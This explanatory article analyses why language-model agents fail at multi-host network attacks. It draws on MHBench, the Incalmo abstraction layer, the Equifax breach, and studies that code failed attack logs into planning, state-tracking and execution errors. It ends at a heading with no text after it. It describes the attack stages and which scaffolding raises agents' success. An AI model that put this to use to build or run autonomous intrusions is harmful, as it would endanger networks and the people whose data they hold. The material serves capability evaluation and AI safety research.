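# Planning and command execution as separate skills in AI network attacks

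## What planning, state tracking and command execution are in a network attack

A network attack is an attempt to get into linked computers without permission, usually to steal data or take control of whatever the computers run. Organisations seldom keep their most valuable data on a machine connected directly to the internet, so an attacker breaks into one machine, learns from it how to reach another, and repeats this until they reach the one they want. Security researchers call any computer on a network a host, and an attack that must pass through several hosts a multi-host attack.

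In a penetration test, a company pays specialists to break into its own network and explain how they did it. Such tests are expensive, and researchers have tried to hand the work to language-model agents, which are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, joined to software that runs the commands a model writes and returns the results. *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested such agents on networks of 25 to 50 hosts, and almost all of them failed to reach a single goal. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, but the question of which part of the job went wrong is still relevant.

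In a network attack, planning is choosing which task to attempt next and when to abandon a line of attack. State tracking is keeping a correct record of the hosts, passwords, access and failures found so far. Command-level execution is turning a chosen task into commands or code that work on the target. A human expert does all three more or less at once, which is one reason it took some effort to tell them apart.

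### The Equifax breach, stage by stage

In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of more than 145 million people from Equifax, one of the three large American credit-reporting companies. The case is well documented, and one of the networks used to test language models recreates it.

Attackers got in through a vulnerability, a weakness they can exploit, in Apache Struts, a widely used open-source package for building web applications. The flaw let outsiders run commands on the computer hosting the application. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, unidentified people scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw on 10 March 2017, two days after the government had published a warning about it. They found it on the server behind the portal where consumers dispute errors in their credit reports. They got in with ready-made software, confirmed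 that they could run commands, and took nothing. On 13 May, in what GAO treats as a separate incident, attackers entered the same portal and stayed for 76 days.

The attackers next found unencrypted credentials (usernames and passwords), which mattered more than the flaw itself. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018) describes them as being in a file, GAO places them in a database, and the FTC, the American consumer-protection regulator, places them in a storage space connected to the portal's databases. In all three accounts, anyone who reached that location could read them. The attackers used these credentials to go beyond the 3 databases that served the portal and open 48 others unrelated to it.

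Lateral movement is using access to one machine to get into the next. The usual defence is to divide a network into segments that can communicate with one another only where the owner allows it. Equifax officials told GAO that the company had not isolated its databases from each other in this way.

The attackers then had to find out what the databases held. They sent about 9,000 queries, and 265 of them returned unencrypted personal data, according to the House Oversight Committee. They took the data out in small portions, over encrypted connections that looked like normal traffic.

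Each stage made demands on all three skills:

| Stage | To decide | To remember | To type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for a way in | Which internet-facing systems to examine, and for which flaw | Which systems answered, and what software each one runs | A scan that covers the right addresses and can detect this flaw |
| Entering the web server | Whether to use the flaw now or keep looking | Which server gave way, and how to return to it | Code that exploits the flaw in this exact version of the software |
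| Searching from the server | Whether to look for passwords here or probe other machines first | Every credential, and where it came from | Searches that bring the credentials into view |
| Moving to the databases | Which of the 48 to try, and in what order | Which credential opens which database, and which ones are already open | A login and a query in the form each database accepts |
| Taking the data out | What is worth taking, by what route, and when to stop | What has already left and what remains | A transfer that completes, and that nobody notices |

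Only the last column comes close to direct evidence. Equifax reconstructed the breach from logs that recorded the attackers' commands. What the attackers were thinking and what notes they kept can only be inferred from the order of those commands. Studying the log of a failed attack by a language model presents a milder form of the same problem.

### The loop, and the graph behind it

In practice, an attack is a loop rather than a straight line through the stages. The attacker chooses a task, executes it, reads the result, corrects their picture of the network, and chooses again. Singer and colleagues describe the agent's job in much the same way and stress that the agent begins without a map of the network. It may start with only a range of internet addresses and a goal. It discovers hosts, flaws and passwords as it goes, so each choice depends on how well it has recorded earlier results.

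Researchers who build test networks have a map of them, which they draw as an attack graph, $G = (S, A, S_0, S_g)$. $S$ is the set of states, each something the attacker has achieved, such as control of a web server. $A \subseteq S \times S$ is the set of actions, drawn as arrows from one state to another. $S_0$ contains the states where an attack can begin, and $S_g$ contains the goal states. An attack fully succeeds when its path includes every state in $S_g$. Singer and colleagues count 246 states in their copy of the Equifax network, with one goal state for each of the 48 databases.

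In the graph, planning is choosing the next arrow, command-level execution is moving the attacker along it, and state tracking is knowing which states the attacker has already reached. The graph also shows dependencies that a count of steps would miss. In the Equifax graph, all 48 goals require the same set of credentials. An agent that fails to find them scores zero, even if it would have handled the databases well, so its score doesn't measure any of the skills needed after that point.

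An error in one skill can also cause what looks like a failure in another. Suppose an agent scans the vulnerable web server with one wrong setting. The scan runs without an error message and lists no flaw, so the agent records the server as secure and moves on, which is sensible given the evidence it has. An observer who sees the agent abandon the only way into the network may call that bad planning, although the mistake was in the scan command. Singer and colleagues saw agents fail in this way. Conversely, an agent that decides to guess passwords on a server where guessing cannot work will produce a long list of failed commands, even though it wrote each one correctly.

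Failures of memory are harder to isolate, but some runs nearly do so. In one that Singer and colleagues describe, a small model called Haiku 3.5 broke into 15 web servers, then spent 35 minutes breaking into all 15 again before it moved on to the databases behind them. Software wrote the commands in that run, and they worked, so the model either lost track of which servers it had already broken into or chose the wrong next step.

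### Why one computer hides the difference

Most earlier tests of language models as hackers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Many involve no break-in; the player may have to crack a cipher, for instance. Others require a single action against a single host, and the harder ones require a series of steps, but still on one machine. According to Singer and colleagues, the challenges used to evaluate PentestGPT, a well-known assistant for penetration testers, have fewer than 10 states each.

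A puzzle of that size requires little planning. The designer has put a flaw on the machine for the player to find, so the player should nearly always keep searching that machine and rarely has to decide when to give up. The puzzle also requires little memory, since everything the player has learned fits on a page or two. If the agent fails, there is only one failed attempt to examine. An agent that succeeds may have recalled the plan instead of making one, because, as Singer and colleagues point out, published solutions to such challenges may be in the models' training data.

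On a network of 50 hosts, these conveniences disappear. A password found on one machine is useful only on another, perhaps a hundred commands later, after pages of output about irrelevant hosts. Searching the same machine more closely may be a mistake. Entering the commands can get easier, however, because much of the work is repetitive. The login command that opened the first database will open the second with a different name and password.

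That repetition makes a large network informative. An agent that empties one database and then stops has already produced working commands for nearly everything the other 47 require, so something other than writing commands probably held it back. A single-host puzzle can't show this because it ends at the first success.

### MHBench

Much of the evidence about these skills comes from MHBench, a test bed of emulated networks. Singer and colleagues, a team from Carnegie Mellon University with one co-author at the AI company Anthropic, built it. The May 2025 version of their paper has 10 networks, and the November 2025 version has 40, each with 22 to 50 hosts. In every network, the attacker has to steal data from or gain control of particular machines.

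The original ten networks test different skills. In the "chain" networks, each of 25 hosts stores credentials for one other host, so the next move is usually obvious and the hard part is continuing to the end. In the "star" networks, 25 hosts share one segment and each has one of three weaknesses, so the attacker needs a wider range of commands. The "dumbbell" networks have 15 web servers on one side and 15 databases on the other. Each web server holds the credentials for a single database, so the attacker has to keep track of which credentials go with which database. Enterprise B, modelled on an office network with four segments, is the hardest planning problem, because only one of the employees' computers leads to the databases and the attacker can't tell which one from the outside. Another network follows the outline of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline. The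 attacker starts from a computer already inside the network and has to reach the machines that control physical equipment. Some networks also require privilege escalation, which means turning an ordinary user's access to a host into an administrator's.

The Equifax copy has two web servers with the Struts flaw (GAO describes one) and 48 database hosts on a second network. A file on one of the web servers, chosen at random, contains the credentials for all 48 hosts. The copy is easier to attack than the original in at least two ways. Public accounts don't give the number of useless credentials mixed in with the useful ones, so Singer and colleagues assumed there were none. The fake consumer records are also stored in files on the database hosts, so the agent doesn't need to run anything like the 9,000 queries that the real attackers needed.

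Scoring follows the attack graph. Full success means that the agent reached every goal, and partial success means that it reached some. A third measure is the share of states the agent reached along a reference path that the researchers worked out by hand, which gives credit for progress short of any goal. Most of the networks have only one path to success. In their main experiments, Singer and colleagues gave each model five attempts per network and reported the best, reasoning that a real attacker can try again. Their headline figures therefore reflect a model's best result in five attempts more than how often it succeeds.

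Two features limit what MHBench can measure. It contains only known vulnerabilities, so it does not test whether a model can discover a new one. That is a fair restriction for a study of this question, and the Equifax attackers also used a flaw that was already public. The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. A pointless scan only wastes a little of the agent's time, but on a defended network it may end the attack. Equifax was for a long time close to the undefended case, because an expired certificate had left encrypted traffic uninspected for about ten months before the breach. On 29 July 2017 an administrator renewed the certificate, inspection resumed, and he soon recognised signs of an intrusion. MHBench probably understates how much poor planning would hurt an attacker facing a company whose monitoring worked.

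### What is in dispute, and why it matters

If commands are a language model's weak point, existing software can make up for it. Attackers typically work with readily available software, according to GAO, and off-the-shelf tools are usually enough. The people who first entered the Equifax portal, for example, had obtained their exploit from somewhere else. A programmer could connect a language model to the same software, and a model that looked harmless with only a command line might become dangerous without any change to the model itself. A safety test that gave it only the command line would have understated the risk.

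Ready-made exploits help a model much less if its weak point is planning rather than command execution. Metasploit, the best-known collection of them, still relies on a person to guide the attack from step to step, and a model that plans badly will choose badly even among good tools. The danger would then grow mainly as models improve, and a command-line test would measure it more accurately. State tracking falls in between. Weak state tracking may also be easy to fix with software, but the fix would be an ordinary database of hosts and passwords rather than a library of exploits.

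Singer and colleagues attribute the models' failures to both planning and command execution. They say the models pick irrelevant commands because they have to plan with the vast range of commands available on the command line, and that they also get many of the relevant commands wrong. The team built an abstraction layer called Incalmo, software that accepts whole tasks such as "scan this network" and works out the commands itself. With it, models reached every goal in 5 of the original 10 networks. But Incalmo also makes planning easier, because it replaces an almost unlimited choice of commands with a menu of five actions. The improvement alone therefore doesn't show whether the models had lacked planning or command skills.

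## The logic of testing planning and execution apart

To find out whether Incalmo helped the models by writing their commands or by shortening their list of choices, researchers have to take over one part of the job and leave the other unchanged. They usually do this with an oracle, a stand-in that never makes a mistake. An oracle planner supplies a correct plan, and the model only has to carry it out. An oracle executor correctly carries out every task the model chooses.

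### Four conditions

Either the model or an oracle can do the planning, and either can do the execution, which makes four conditions. When the model does both, its score is what an ordinary capability test would report. With an oracle executor, any failure must come from the model's choices, so the score measures planning. With an oracle planner, failures come from the model's commands, so the score measures execution. With two oracles, the model does nothing and the score should be 100%. If it is lower, the test is faulty, perhaps because the network has no route to the goal or because one of the oracles makes mistakes.

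The rise from the unaided score to the score with one oracle shows how much a developer would gain by fixing only the weakness that oracle covers. The remaining gap to 100% shows how much the other weakness still lowers the score. Researchers who have run only two of the four conditions can easily confuse the two measures.

The four conditions don't test state tracking separately, which would require an oracle for it and eight conditions. Whether the oracle planner or the model tracks state depends on how the researchers build the planner. A planner that gives a new instruction after every result has to track which hosts the attacker already controls, so it takes over that task from the model. If the plan is written out in advance, the model still has to track its own progress through it.

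### Why the credit depends on the order

A hypothetical model chooses the right plan in 30% of its attempts and gets the commands right in 20%. An attempt succeeds only if both are right. If the two are independent, so that a good plan makes working commands neither more nor less likely, the model succeeds unaided in $0.3 \times 0.2 = 6\%$ of attempts.

| | Model executes | Oracle executes |
|---|---|---|
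| **Model plans** | 6% | 30% |
| **Oracle plans** | 20% | 100% |

If the researchers add the oracle executor first, success rises from 6% to 30%, a gain of 24 points. If they add it after the oracle planner, success rises from 20% to 100%, a gain of 80 points. The planner's gain is 14 points if it is added first and 70 if it is added second. The model is the same in all these experiments. The executor helps less when added first because an attempt with the wrong plan fails even with perfect commands, and without the oracle planner, 70% of attempts have the wrong plan.

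A team that ran only the first experiment might report that execution accounted for 24 points and call it a modest problem, even though execution is this model's weaker skill. The 30% is more useful than the 24 points because it is the rate at which the model plans correctly.

One way to settle on a single figure is to average over both orders. The executor then gets $(24 + 80)/2 = 52$ points and the planner $(14 + 70)/2 = 42$, which add up to the full 94 points between 6% and 100%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a payoff among partners who earned it together. For any number of parts, the credit due to part $i$ is

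$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts, $S$ runs over every group of parts that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the success rate when the researchers have improved only the parts in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. With two parts it is always one half. The result is a fair division, but it is not a prediction. No experiment on the invented model would ever show a gain of 52 points.

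Measuring each oracle's effect as a ratio gives the same result in either order. The oracle executor multiplies the success rate by five, from 6% to 30% if added first or from 20% to 100% if added second. The oracle planner multiplies it by three and a third. Logarithms turn these products into sums, since $\log 0.06 = \log 0.3 + \log 0.2$, so each skill gets a fixed share of the shortfall, 57% for execution and 43% for planning.

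Logarithms make the order irrelevant only because the example assumes that planning and execution succeed independently. If the model plans well and executes commands well on the same easy networks, its unaided success might be 15%, even with the same planning and execution rates of 30% and 20%. Adding the oracle executor first would then double success, from 15% to 30%, while adding it after the oracle planner would multiply success by five, from 20% to 100%. The logarithm is also undefined when the unaided score is zero, as it was for most of the models that Singer and colleagues tested without Incalmo.

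The scoring rule also matters, because MHBench reports the best of five attempts. If the attempts were independent, scoring this way would change the four scores in the table to 27%, 83%, 67% and 100%. The oracle executor would then add 57 points when introduced first but only 33 when introduced second, which reverses the earlier pattern even though the model's skills are the same. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misreads a network once may misread it all five times. The true effect would therefore be smaller.

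### Substitutes for an oracle

Without an oracle, researchers can put a stronger model in one role and a weaker one in another. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided an agent into four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and began with a small model, Llama 3 8B, in all of them. They then replaced it with a second model in each of the 16 possible combinations of modules and computed Shapley values.

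With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the replacement, success on command-line tasks rose from 1% to 61%. Reasoning accounted for about 46 of those points, planning for 8 and action for 7. On formal mathematical proofs, the same replacement raised success from 5% to 85%, and action accounted for 66 points. Which skill matters most therefore depends heavily on the task, and also on how the skills are labelled. The reasoning module decided what to do next in light of the latest result, which is a large part of planning in a network attack. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the command-line tasks were ordinary system administration in familiar formats, which Yang and colleagues say is why action contributed so little.

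The Shapley values also depend on the starting model, and they shifted when GPT-3.5 Turbo replaced Llama in a repeat of one group of tasks. The two versions agreed on which model was the better reasoner in 92% of pairs, but on which was the better planner in only 72%.

Other studies have combined different planners and executors. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 84 everyday office tasks, such as payments and calendar entries, and found that a weak planner reduced success more than a weak executor did. A memory of earlier steps helped the planner but made no difference to the executor. However, the executor only had to call ready-made functions, which is much easier than writing commands for an unfamiliar server. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested three models in both roles on web-browsing tasks, and pairs of different models generally did better than one model in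 both roles. GPT-4.1 mini seemed better at writing plans and Gemini 2.5 Flash better at carrying them out, so even models of similar general ability can have different strengths in planning and execution.

Asking a model to plan differs from giving it a correct plan. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common additions to an agent, including an instruction to break the task into smaller goals. For an 8-billion-parameter model answering questions that required several facts, this instruction had a negative Shapley value, meaning that on average it made the agent slightly worse. Some additions helped one model and hurt another. A prompt to check its own work lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter model with tools from 0.28 to 0.21 on a scale of 0 to 1, but raised that of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.37 to 0.44, although Liu ran the larger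 model only once. However, a formula that assigned each addition a fixed effect accounted for 92% of the variation among the smaller model's 32 scores. Order can therefore matter much less in practice than in the invented example.

### Why an abstraction layer is not an oracle executor

A pure oracle executor would accept the same small steps the model would otherwise type and make sure each one worked. An abstraction layer instead accepts whole tasks, which changes what the model has to plan.

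Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack takes 30 commands and the model has 10 options for each. That gives $10^{30}$ possible sequences. If an abstraction layer reduces the same attack to 6 tasks with 5 options each, there are only $5^6 = 15{,}625$. A model does not choose at random, so this comparison exaggerates how much the layer helps. But suppose the model picks the right option 95% of the time, and every command works in both cases. It then makes 30 choices without a mistake in 21% of attempts, and 6 choices in 74%. All of that improvement comes from having fewer choices to make, but anyone who treated the layer as an oracle executor would attribute the improvement to execution. Singer and colleagues later removed parts of Incalmo to try to separate the two effects.

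The idea of planning with larger actions has been around in AI since at least the early 1970s. Its best-known formal version comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They call a larger action an option and define it by three things:

- an initiation set, $I$, which contains the situations in which the option is available;
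- a policy, $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing each small action while the option runs;
- a termination condition, $\beta$, which gives the probability that the option ends in each situation it reaches.

"Scan this network" fits the definition well. The attacker can choose it only if they have access to a machine that can reach the network, software picks the individual commands, and the scan ends when it has covered every address.

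Sutton and colleagues' main illustration is a grid of cells divided into four rooms connected by doorways. A program can move one cell up, down, left or right, but a third of the time it goes in a wrong direction. It also has eight options, each of which takes it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two doorways. The goal was set in a doorway, and the program planned by working backwards from it. After two rounds of planning with single moves, it had worked out the value of only the cells within two steps of the goal, whereas two rounds with the doorway options gave it an optimal plan for the whole grid.

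The program executed its steps just as unreliably with the options as without them, but planning still became much faster because each option contained a small piece of planning that someone had already done. Incalmo's tasks also contain pieces of planning. Whoever wrote the software behind "scan this network" already decided which scans to run and in what order.

Options can also hinder planning. When the goal was in the middle of a room, a program that had only the doorway options could never plan a route to it, since every option ended at a door. An attack menu that lacked a necessary task would cause the same failure, which would look like bad planning in the results. Adding options doesn't always help, and Sutton and colleagues cite work in which extra options slowed planning.

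### What feedback does to the arithmetic

The four conditions are easiest to interpret if the model makes a plan and then executes it, but in a network attack, each result influences the next decision. For the agent that gave up on the only way into a network after a faulty scan, an oracle executor would correct the scan, so the agent would see the flaw and make a better next decision. The score with an oracle executor would then be higher than the rate at which the model plans well with its own commands.

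A good planner can also compensate for weak execution by noticing a failed command and trying again or taking another route. In the invented example, the model carries out a correct plan successfully 20% of the time. If an oracle planner could detect each failure and order a new attempt, five independent attempts would raise the success rate to 67%. Supplying a fixed plan is therefore a different experiment from supplying a planner that reacts, even if researchers call both conditions an oracle planner. The fixed plan measures execution more strictly, while the reactive planner is closer to an attack directed by a skilled human.

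### Execution with the plan supplied

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) created one of the purest versions of the fixed-plan condition. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had nothing to decide, because the words supplied the plan and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge the task required.

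They begin with some simple arithmetic about long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and can't correct a mistake, it completes $t$ steps with probability $p^t$. The number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If one wrong step ends the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. The two models would be hard to tell apart on a short test, though one can do a job ten times as long as the other. This calculation is too harsh for a network attack, where the model can usually try again after a failed command, but it shows how a small weakness in execution can stay hidden on a single-host puzzle.

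The models did worse than a constant error rate would predict. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, yet by the 15th turn even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, but errors in the record lowered their accuracy too.

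Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it is another reason to doubt independence. An attack agent usually works with a long record of its own failed commands. If the effect applies there, each failure makes the next more likely. They did not test attacks, but they report the effect in more realistic agent tests, including ALFWorld, a text game of household chores.

Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before acting, did not show the effect. Qwen3's reasoning versions were as accurate at turn 100 after a record full of errors as after a clean one. Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude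 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. These scores date from 2025 and developers have since replaced all of the models, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

Sinha and colleagues attribute these failures to execution, but they use the word broadly enough to include state tracking, which here means keeping a running total. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers, or only had to add them, than when they had to do both and carry the total forward. So the experiment rules out planning as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the models fail at performing a step or at remembering the result of the last one. The task is also artificial, as they acknowledge. It has one correct plan and very few possible actions, whereas an attack has many of both.

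### Whether agents carry out their own plans

In most agents the model writes its own plan, so it could plan well and then do something else. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested for this in three recent models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B), using household chores in ALFWorld, two sets of web tasks and a set of software repairs.

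The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agent had no explicit plan and acted, read the result and acted again. In the second, the model wrote a plan before the agent ran the same loop with the plan in view. In the third, the model chose one of four kinds of plan, and software made the agent follow that structure. Depending on the kind chosen, the agent followed a fixed list of steps, revised the list as it went, divided the job into smaller goals for separate workers, or tried several plans from a fresh start and kept the best result.

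Agents that only had the plan in view often departed from it. On the chores, the software repairs and one of the web task sets, they completed all the checkable steps in the declared order in 12% to 45% of runs. (The abstract gives 22% to 45%, but the detailed results include a lower figure for Gemma on software repairs.) On the chores, agents kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, but hardly ever kept to plans of more than seven steps.

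These percentages are rough. A program checked the runs, and when two people independently judged 100 of them, they agreed only 71% of the time, not far above chance. The program's agreement with each person was about as weak. A measure of faithfulness to the plan would also penalise some good decisions, because an attacker who begins without a map of the network should expect to abandon most of the first plan.

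Success rates are firmer evidence. On the chores, DeepSeek succeeded in 44% of runs with no plan, 48% with the plan in view and 92% with the best of the enforced structures. Oota and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from plan execution. But DeepSeek's best structure tries about three plans per task, which gives it more chances to succeed. These extra attempts explain only part of the gain. When Oota and colleagues also gave the plain loop three runs and let the same judge pick the best, it still finished 12 to 38 points behind on the chores, depending on the model. Dividing the job into smaller goals, without trying several whole plans, brought DeepSeek to 84%.

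The fixed list comes closest to testing execution alone, because the software only makes the agent follow the listed steps. Compared with merely having a plan in view, it raised success on the chores from 48% to 56% for DeepSeek, from 54% to 55% for Qwen, and from 15% to 52% for Gemma. The comparison is inexact because the agents with a plan merely in view had chosen their own kind of plan, but it suggests that failure to follow a plan was a serious weakness in Gemma and a small one in the other two. Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from structures that also revised, divided or multiplied its plans, and so helped with planning as much as with execution.

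## Logs of failed attacks, coded by type of error

An agent's log lists each command it ran, the output that came back and, in most systems, the model's stated reason for running it. Researchers can estimate how common each type of error is, without building an oracle, by labelling the errors in the logs of failed attacks, a procedure social scientists call coding. Earlier explanations of failure were mostly impressions. Singer and colleagues quote one evaluation which found that models often had good insights but sometimes executed them poorly, and sometimes stayed with a strategy that had already failed. These findings point to problems in both execution and planning but don't show which caused more failures.

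### How researchers code a log

Coders need something to compare the log with. For each network, Singer and colleagues worked out by hand a minimal sequence of commands that completes the attack, which serves as the reference solution. In their notation, a command turns three inputs into an output:

$$c:(h, n, p) \mapsto o$$

Here $h$ is the machine that runs the command, $n$ is the command's name, $p$ is its parameters and $o$ is its output. If an attacker scans a network from their own machine, $h$ is that machine, $n$ is the name of the scanning program, $p$ includes the addresses to scan, and $o$ is the list of computers and services that answered.

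Three rules turn the comparison into labels:

- The agent has reached a state in the attack graph if the output of one of its commands contains the same keywords as the reference output, such as the catalogue number of a known vulnerability.
- A command is irrelevant if its host and name do not appear in any command of the reference solution.
- A relevant command is wrongly implemented if its parameters are wrong or it contains a syntax error.

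Software helps with the matching, because a single log often runs to thousands of lines. Singer and colleagues then checked by hand whether the commands marked irrelevant belonged to another valid route. They do not say how many people checked. Their rules require less judgement than most, but a second person coding the same logs would have shown how much they still require.

These labels do not match planning and execution exactly. When an agent attacks from its own machine, the target is one of the command's parameters, so the right scan run against the wrong part of the network counts as relevant but wrongly implemented, even though the mistake was a poor choice of target. No label covers poor state tracking. An agent that breaks into the same 15 servers twice, as Haiku 3.5 did, could repeat the break-ins without any command counting as an error, because each one would match a step in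 the reference solution.

### Irrelevant and faulty commands on MHBench

Singer and colleagues applied the rule for states to agents that had only a command line. In the best of several attempts, the agents reached between 1% and 30% of the states in the attack graph, depending on the model and the network. In an early version of the experiment, with three models, only Sonnet 3.5 stole anything. It took one of the 25 files in a chain network in a single attempt. PentestGPT took nothing, even when a person typed in the commands it suggested.

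A low percentage may reflect a single error rather than many different ones. In the Equifax copy, for example, an agent that breaks in but misses the one set of credentials will score very low.

Coding individual commands takes much more manual work, so Singer and colleagues did it for only two networks, the Equifax copy and a chain network, where the agents had done best. Between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant. The agents tried to guess passwords, looked for misconfigured files and attacked services that had no exploitable flaw.

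The paper gives the rate of wrongly implemented commands as 6–41% of relevant commands in the text, but as 6–41% of commands in the chart caption. The text's version fits the definitions better, because Singer and colleagues first set aside the irrelevant commands and then look for faults only among the rest. On this reading, the agents implemented 59–94% of their relevant commands correctly. At most 53% of all commands were relevant and at most 41% of those were faulty, so faulty relevant commands made up at most 22% of the total. The caption's wording would raise that maximum to 41%. On either reading, irrelevant commands outnumbered faulty ones in every case, because at least 47% of commands were irrelevant.

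Singer and colleagues also found that the agents' control of captured hosts was unreliable. An attacker who has broken into a computer needs a dependable way to keep sending it commands, and professional attackers usually use software for this. Without it, an attacker may have to break in again or may lose access to everything behind that host. This weakness is hard to classify as planning or execution, because the agent can choose a sensible task and type the commands correctly but no longer have a working connection.

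They also describe context bloat, in which old output fills the record that a model rereads before each decision. They give figures of 108 commands and 54,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or about 500 tokens per command. Much of that is likely to be output that the agent never needs again.

### Two hundred failed runs

Counting commands gives the most weight to whatever an agent does most often, which may not be what made it fail. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) instead gives each failed run a single label. The study tested five open-source attack agents (PentestGPT, AutoPT, PentestAgent, VulnBot and Cochise), each with four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4), and labelled 40 failed runs from each agent.

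Two researchers coded the logs independently, drawing their categories from the logs instead of fixing them in advance. They called a failure a capability gap if the agent described the right approach but lacked the tool or got the command wrong. They called it a complexity barrier if the agent had used its tools successfully earlier in the run but could not work out how to reach the goal. They settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final counts don't show how often they initially disagreed. Such judgements can vary a lot. The two people who judged Oota and colleagues' runs, for example, agreed on only 71% of them.

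Capability gaps accounted for 42% of the failures and complexity barriers for 58%. The last column of this table matches the failure categories to the skills discussed here.

| What went wrong | Share of the 200 runs | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacked a tool or used the wrong syntax | 26% | Command-level execution, unless the tool was missing |
| It misread output or lacked knowledge | 16% | Unclear |
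| It lost earlier findings | 18% | State tracking |
| It committed too early to one line of attack | 16% | Planning |
| It kept exploring and never attacked | 12% | Planning |
| It completed separate stages but failed to connect them | 12% | Planning or state tracking |

State tracking accounts for 18% to 30% of the failures, depending on how many of the unconnected stages belong to it, and planning accounts for 28% to 40%. The 42% for capability gaps overstates how much trouble models had writing commands, because it includes missing tools and gaps in knowledge. Gaps in knowledge can affect planning as much as execution, since an agent can't choose an attack it doesn't know about. The sample is fairly small, so chance alone could move the 58% by about seven points in either direction and could easily change the order of the smaller categories.

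In 16% of the runs, the planning error was exploring too little before committing to a line of attack, and in 12% it was exploring too much. An instruction to explore more carefully would help with the first problem and make the second worse. Deng and colleagues say both happen because agents cannot tell whether a line of attack will take 3 steps or 30. That explanation is plausible, and they built an agent around it, but the logs alone don't establish it, because they show that an agent persisted for too long but not why.

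The lost findings were typically credentials that the agent had discovered early in the attack. When it needed them later, it had to find them again or it failed to log in. Deng and colleagues tested whether long records cause such losses by measuring a model's accuracy as its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, filled up. Accuracy began to fall from 94% when the window was about 40% full, and was down to 78% at 60% full and 61% at 80% full. The 54,000 tokens from MHBench would fill only 27% of a window of 200,000 tokens, a common size in 2025. If the same pattern applied there, length alone would explain few of the failures on MHBench. The record's contents may have mattered more. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, a record full of errors led to new ones.

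### XBOW and GOAD

Deng and colleagues examined the failed runs from three benchmarks and found that the causes of failure differed sharply between two of them, XBOW and GOAD. XBOW consists of 104 short web-hacking tasks, most of which take one to three steps. The tasks include slipping database commands into an input field, planting code that will run in another visitor's browser, and getting around a login check. GOAD (Game of Active Directory) is a network of five Windows hosts. Active Directory is the Microsoft software that many organisations use to manage their employees' accounts and permissions. GOAD's hosts are split among several domains, each with its own accounts, and a successful attack has to link 5 to 10 steps across them. The third benchmark has 13 practice machines that the agent attacks one at a time.

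Deng and colleagues report that better tools resolve 68% of the failures on XBOW, while 79% of those on GOAD persist regardless of the tools. The exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the difference, which is expected because XBOW tasks take only one to three steps and leave little room for bad planning or lost information.

To check their classification, Deng and colleagues gave PentestGPT the tool documentation and instructions it had been missing, which raised its completion rate on the XBOW tasks from 27% to 38%. The additions fixed only 15% of the failures (11 of every 73), far below 68%. A more thorough set of tools in their own agent fixed about 30%. Both results probably underestimate what tools could do, because neither test could supply everything that might have been missing, and an agent that gets past one obstacle may fail at the next. Still, the 68% seems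 to be the share of failures that the coders judged to be capability gaps, not the share that better tools fixed.

The figure for GOAD may underestimate the value of tools. Cochise, an agent built by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito for attacking Active Directory networks, captured one host with GPT-4o and two with each of the other three models. None of the other four agents captured more than one host with any model. Deng and colleagues attribute Cochise's lead to specialised attack techniques that the others lacked. So tools designed for this kind of network helped, although Cochise's hierarchical planner may also have contributed. GOAD is also a single network, so many of the failures on it may have come from the same few obstacles.

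The coding rule partly explains the contrast between the two benchmarks. A failure can count as a complexity barrier only if the agent had already used its tools successfully, and a long attack gives it many more chances to do that than a short task. If an agent gets its first command wrong and stops, the failure will almost always count as a capability gap, even if the agent's plan would have failed later.

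The overall split of 42% to 58% depends on the mix of tests. A sample drawn only from XBOW would have given 68% to 32%, and one drawn only from GOAD would have given 21% to 79%. Deng and colleagues say they sampled proportionally across the benchmarks, but this can't mean in proportion to the number of targets. XBOW has 85% of the targets, counting each practice machine and each GOAD host as one. But since capability gaps made up 68% of XBOW failures and 42% of failures overall, XBOW can have supplied at most 62% of the runs. The GOAD figure is more relevant than the overall one for understanding why agents fail on networks of many hosts.

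### A lower figure for tool errors

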